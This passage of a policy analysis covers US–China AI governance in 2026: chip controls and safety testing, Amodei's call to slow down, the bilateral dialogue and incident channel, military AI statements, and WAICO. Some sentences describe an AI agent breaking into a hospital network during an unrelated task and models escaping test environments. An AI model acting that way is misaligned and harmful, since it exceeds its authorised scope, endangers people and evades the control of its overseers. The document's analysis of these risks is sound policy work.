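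Several people he spoke to said this shortage also harms safety, because a lab with too few chips is more likely to cut corners on testing. They argued that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Huawei's chips are about two generations behind | What practitioners told Graylin |
| Scarce chips leave less for safety testing | What several interviewees told Graylin |
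| Monthly Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026 | Concordia AI's count |
| Ten attempts at a simulated network attack cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 | AISI's calculation from advertised prices |

The claim about testing is plausible, but no measurements support it. A good study would compare how much computing power laboratories used for safety before and after the controls tightened, but developers do not publish those figures. The growth in papers shows that Chinese safety research can expand under the controls, but not how much faster it would have grown without them.

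The cost of testing depends on how thorough it is. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a $460 test uses 230 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used to train V3. No frontier developer would skip one such test for lack of chips. But a developer that ran 100 of these tests on each of 50 saved copies of a model would spend $2.3 million, compared with about $5.6 million for all of V3's training at the same rent. A shortage of chips could therefore matter a great deal for testing throughout training, which would help most against a loss of control.

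But extra chips would not necessarily go to safety. In the table above, giving both developers more computing power does not change what either gains by releasing first. A laboratory short of customers might use the chips to train a larger model or serve more users. The people who made the argument also want to buy more chips, which is a reason to want better evidence before accepting it.

Part of the chip shortage may be China's choice. American licences allow sales of Nvidia's H200, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Washington has meanwhile added restrictions on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, which Graylin says Chinese developers rely on. If those restrictions work, the shortage's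 effect on safety testing may become easier to see.

The controls could also improve safety indirectly, by slowing the development of dangerous abilities and giving defenders more time. Graylin thinks they significantly hinder Chinese developers, but that the industry has adapted and that tightening them further would bring smaller benefits while increasing distrust. That distrust makes it harder for the two governments to agree to slow down together.

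### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI was developing so fast that it could threaten human survival. He called on American laboratories to slow their work so that safeguards could keep up, and he wanted regulators to step in as well. His plan included the embedded evaluators that Poe Zhao compared with China's filing process.

The Trump administration rejected any such slowdown and said the United States could not slow down because China was not doing so, according to the Trivium China Podcast. China's foreign ministry rejected coordinating a slowdown with the United States or its laboratories. Global Times questioned Amodei's motives, and an opinion article in China Daily called his letter a "self-serving bid for profit."

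The foreign ministry's answer matters most because the ministry speaks for the government. The Party controls both newspapers, so their criticism of a foreign executive was unlikely to contradict official policy, but it does not commit the government to anything.

These answers could mean that Beijing will not accept any limits on AI development. China rejected Amodei's plan without proposing a slowdown of its own. The government could have called Amodei a hypocrite and still offered to hold back models above some level of danger. The same month, TC260 published its third framework, which made innovation the first priority and included no plan for pausing development.

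Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads them differently. She thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. On this view, China objects mainly to limits that its rivals set. She points to the amount of AI regulation Beijing is already planning. The foreign ministry also cited the new framework when reporters asked about the American warnings.

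This objection is easier to understand because the best American models are still ahead of the best Chinese ones, whereas A and B started level in the table. If both countries stopped for a year, the Americans would keep their lead. Chinese officials could therefore see a joint pause as a way to preserve that lead, even if Amodei proposed it sincerely. They have a similar complaint about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Schaefer says China has begun to call American efforts to ban the practice unfair trade and an attempt at technological domination.

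Schaefer's reading fits the official statements better, and China has shown that it will write its own restrictions, such as the October draft that would ban exports of AI that can escape test environments. But none of its rules so far would stop a Chinese laboratory from training a more powerful model. A domestic limit that held back a leading Chinese developer would be good evidence for her view. Until Beijing adopts one, it's also possible that the government welcomes rules only as long as they don't slow Chinese companies down.

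### When rivalry increases concern

Competition can also make a government more worried about AI. In September, for example, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in an essay about American models such as Mythos. The essay also touched on existential risks and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy, according to the Trivium podcast.

A minister who might have ignored an abstract warning about AI has a strong reason to study a rival's hacking tool. Officials who learn what Mythos can do to a Chinese power company will also understand what a Chinese model with the same skills could do. Their ministry might then support better tests and stronger defences, which would also help against criminals and runaway AI agents.

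The same warning can lead officials to speed up, because a country that fears a rival's model may want an equally good one. Bessent, for example, said that American laboratories had to stay ahead to counter dangerous uses of Chinese AI. If each government treats the other's progress as the main danger, both can become more worried about AI and still refuse to slow down.

### The China–US dialogue

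China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, 聯合新聞網 reports. Both are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, but they mainly handle trade, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks on safety.

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

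Neither text promised limits on development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not publicly say he wanted to leave AI where it is.

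An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an agent built by the hypothetical Hangzhou company breaks into an American hospital network while working on an unrelated task. American investigators trace the intrusion to China and suspect a deliberate attack. A Chinese official could use the channel to explain what happened and help stop the agent, but only if the company had already told the government.

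In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says he thinks both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They then need a threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the channel. China has part of such a system in the CAC's four-hour rule, which covers serious cyber incidents. The rule might not cover a model that escaped from a test environment and was caught before it did any damage, although such an escape would be a valuable warning for laboratories in both countries.

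The governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account of the Chinese state broadcaster, calls for shared definitions of a major risk and a serious loss of control, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for a side that fails to report. These proposals would make the channel much more useful, but they are not an agreed agenda.

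Even a well-designed channel depends on governments being willing to share bad news. Schaefer thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off after a major AI incident rather than share what had happened. Graylin found a more hopeful precedent at the Shanghai conference, where speakers cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, though they remained adversaries. But each navy could see the other's ships, whereas a government may not know what is happening inside a foreign laboratory.

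### What happened in November

Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies. The next day, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

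The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, so the new understanding would be broader. But neither government has explained what counts as a major military action, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would check compliance.

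An understanding about armies also does nothing to slow the race between developers. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent had said earlier in November that he expected the countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be more relevant, because if testers in both countries used similar methods, each government could better judge whether the other's developers were taking precautions. Most of the gain would depend on the developers running the tests.

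That exchange was a matter for the next official dialogue, which 聯合新聞網 reported was set for 27 November. On 24 November, with the dialogue still upcoming, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. By then the November diplomacy had produced the statement on military AI, but no announced agreement on testing, reporting incidents or delaying dangerous models.

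A broader deal looks unlikely for now. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The talks can still continue. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

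### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up an organisation that does not need American consent. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. No major Western democracy joined.

According to Graylin, critics of WAICO see it as a rival to the United Nations that lets China set technical standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Supporters think it could work alongside the UN, because its plans for training and access to computing power closely match a proposed UN fund for AI. Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions and the supporters are right about the programme itself, and he recommends that other countries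 take part as observers.

WAICO will probably do little to ease competition at the frontier. The United States is not a member, and most other members have no companies that train frontier models. Its plans so far focus on spreading the benefits of AI, which also wins users for Chinese technology. Many members may prefer this focus. When the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that month, most non-governmental groups that made submissions ranked safety first, while governments put more emphasis on building their own capacity.

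Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work and perhaps linked to the UN. WAICO could help its members prepare for such a standard. But a standard would affect the race only if American developers followed it too. According to Interfax-Ukraine (2026), Trump told the APEC summit in November that he would not allow any global regulation that might hold AI back.
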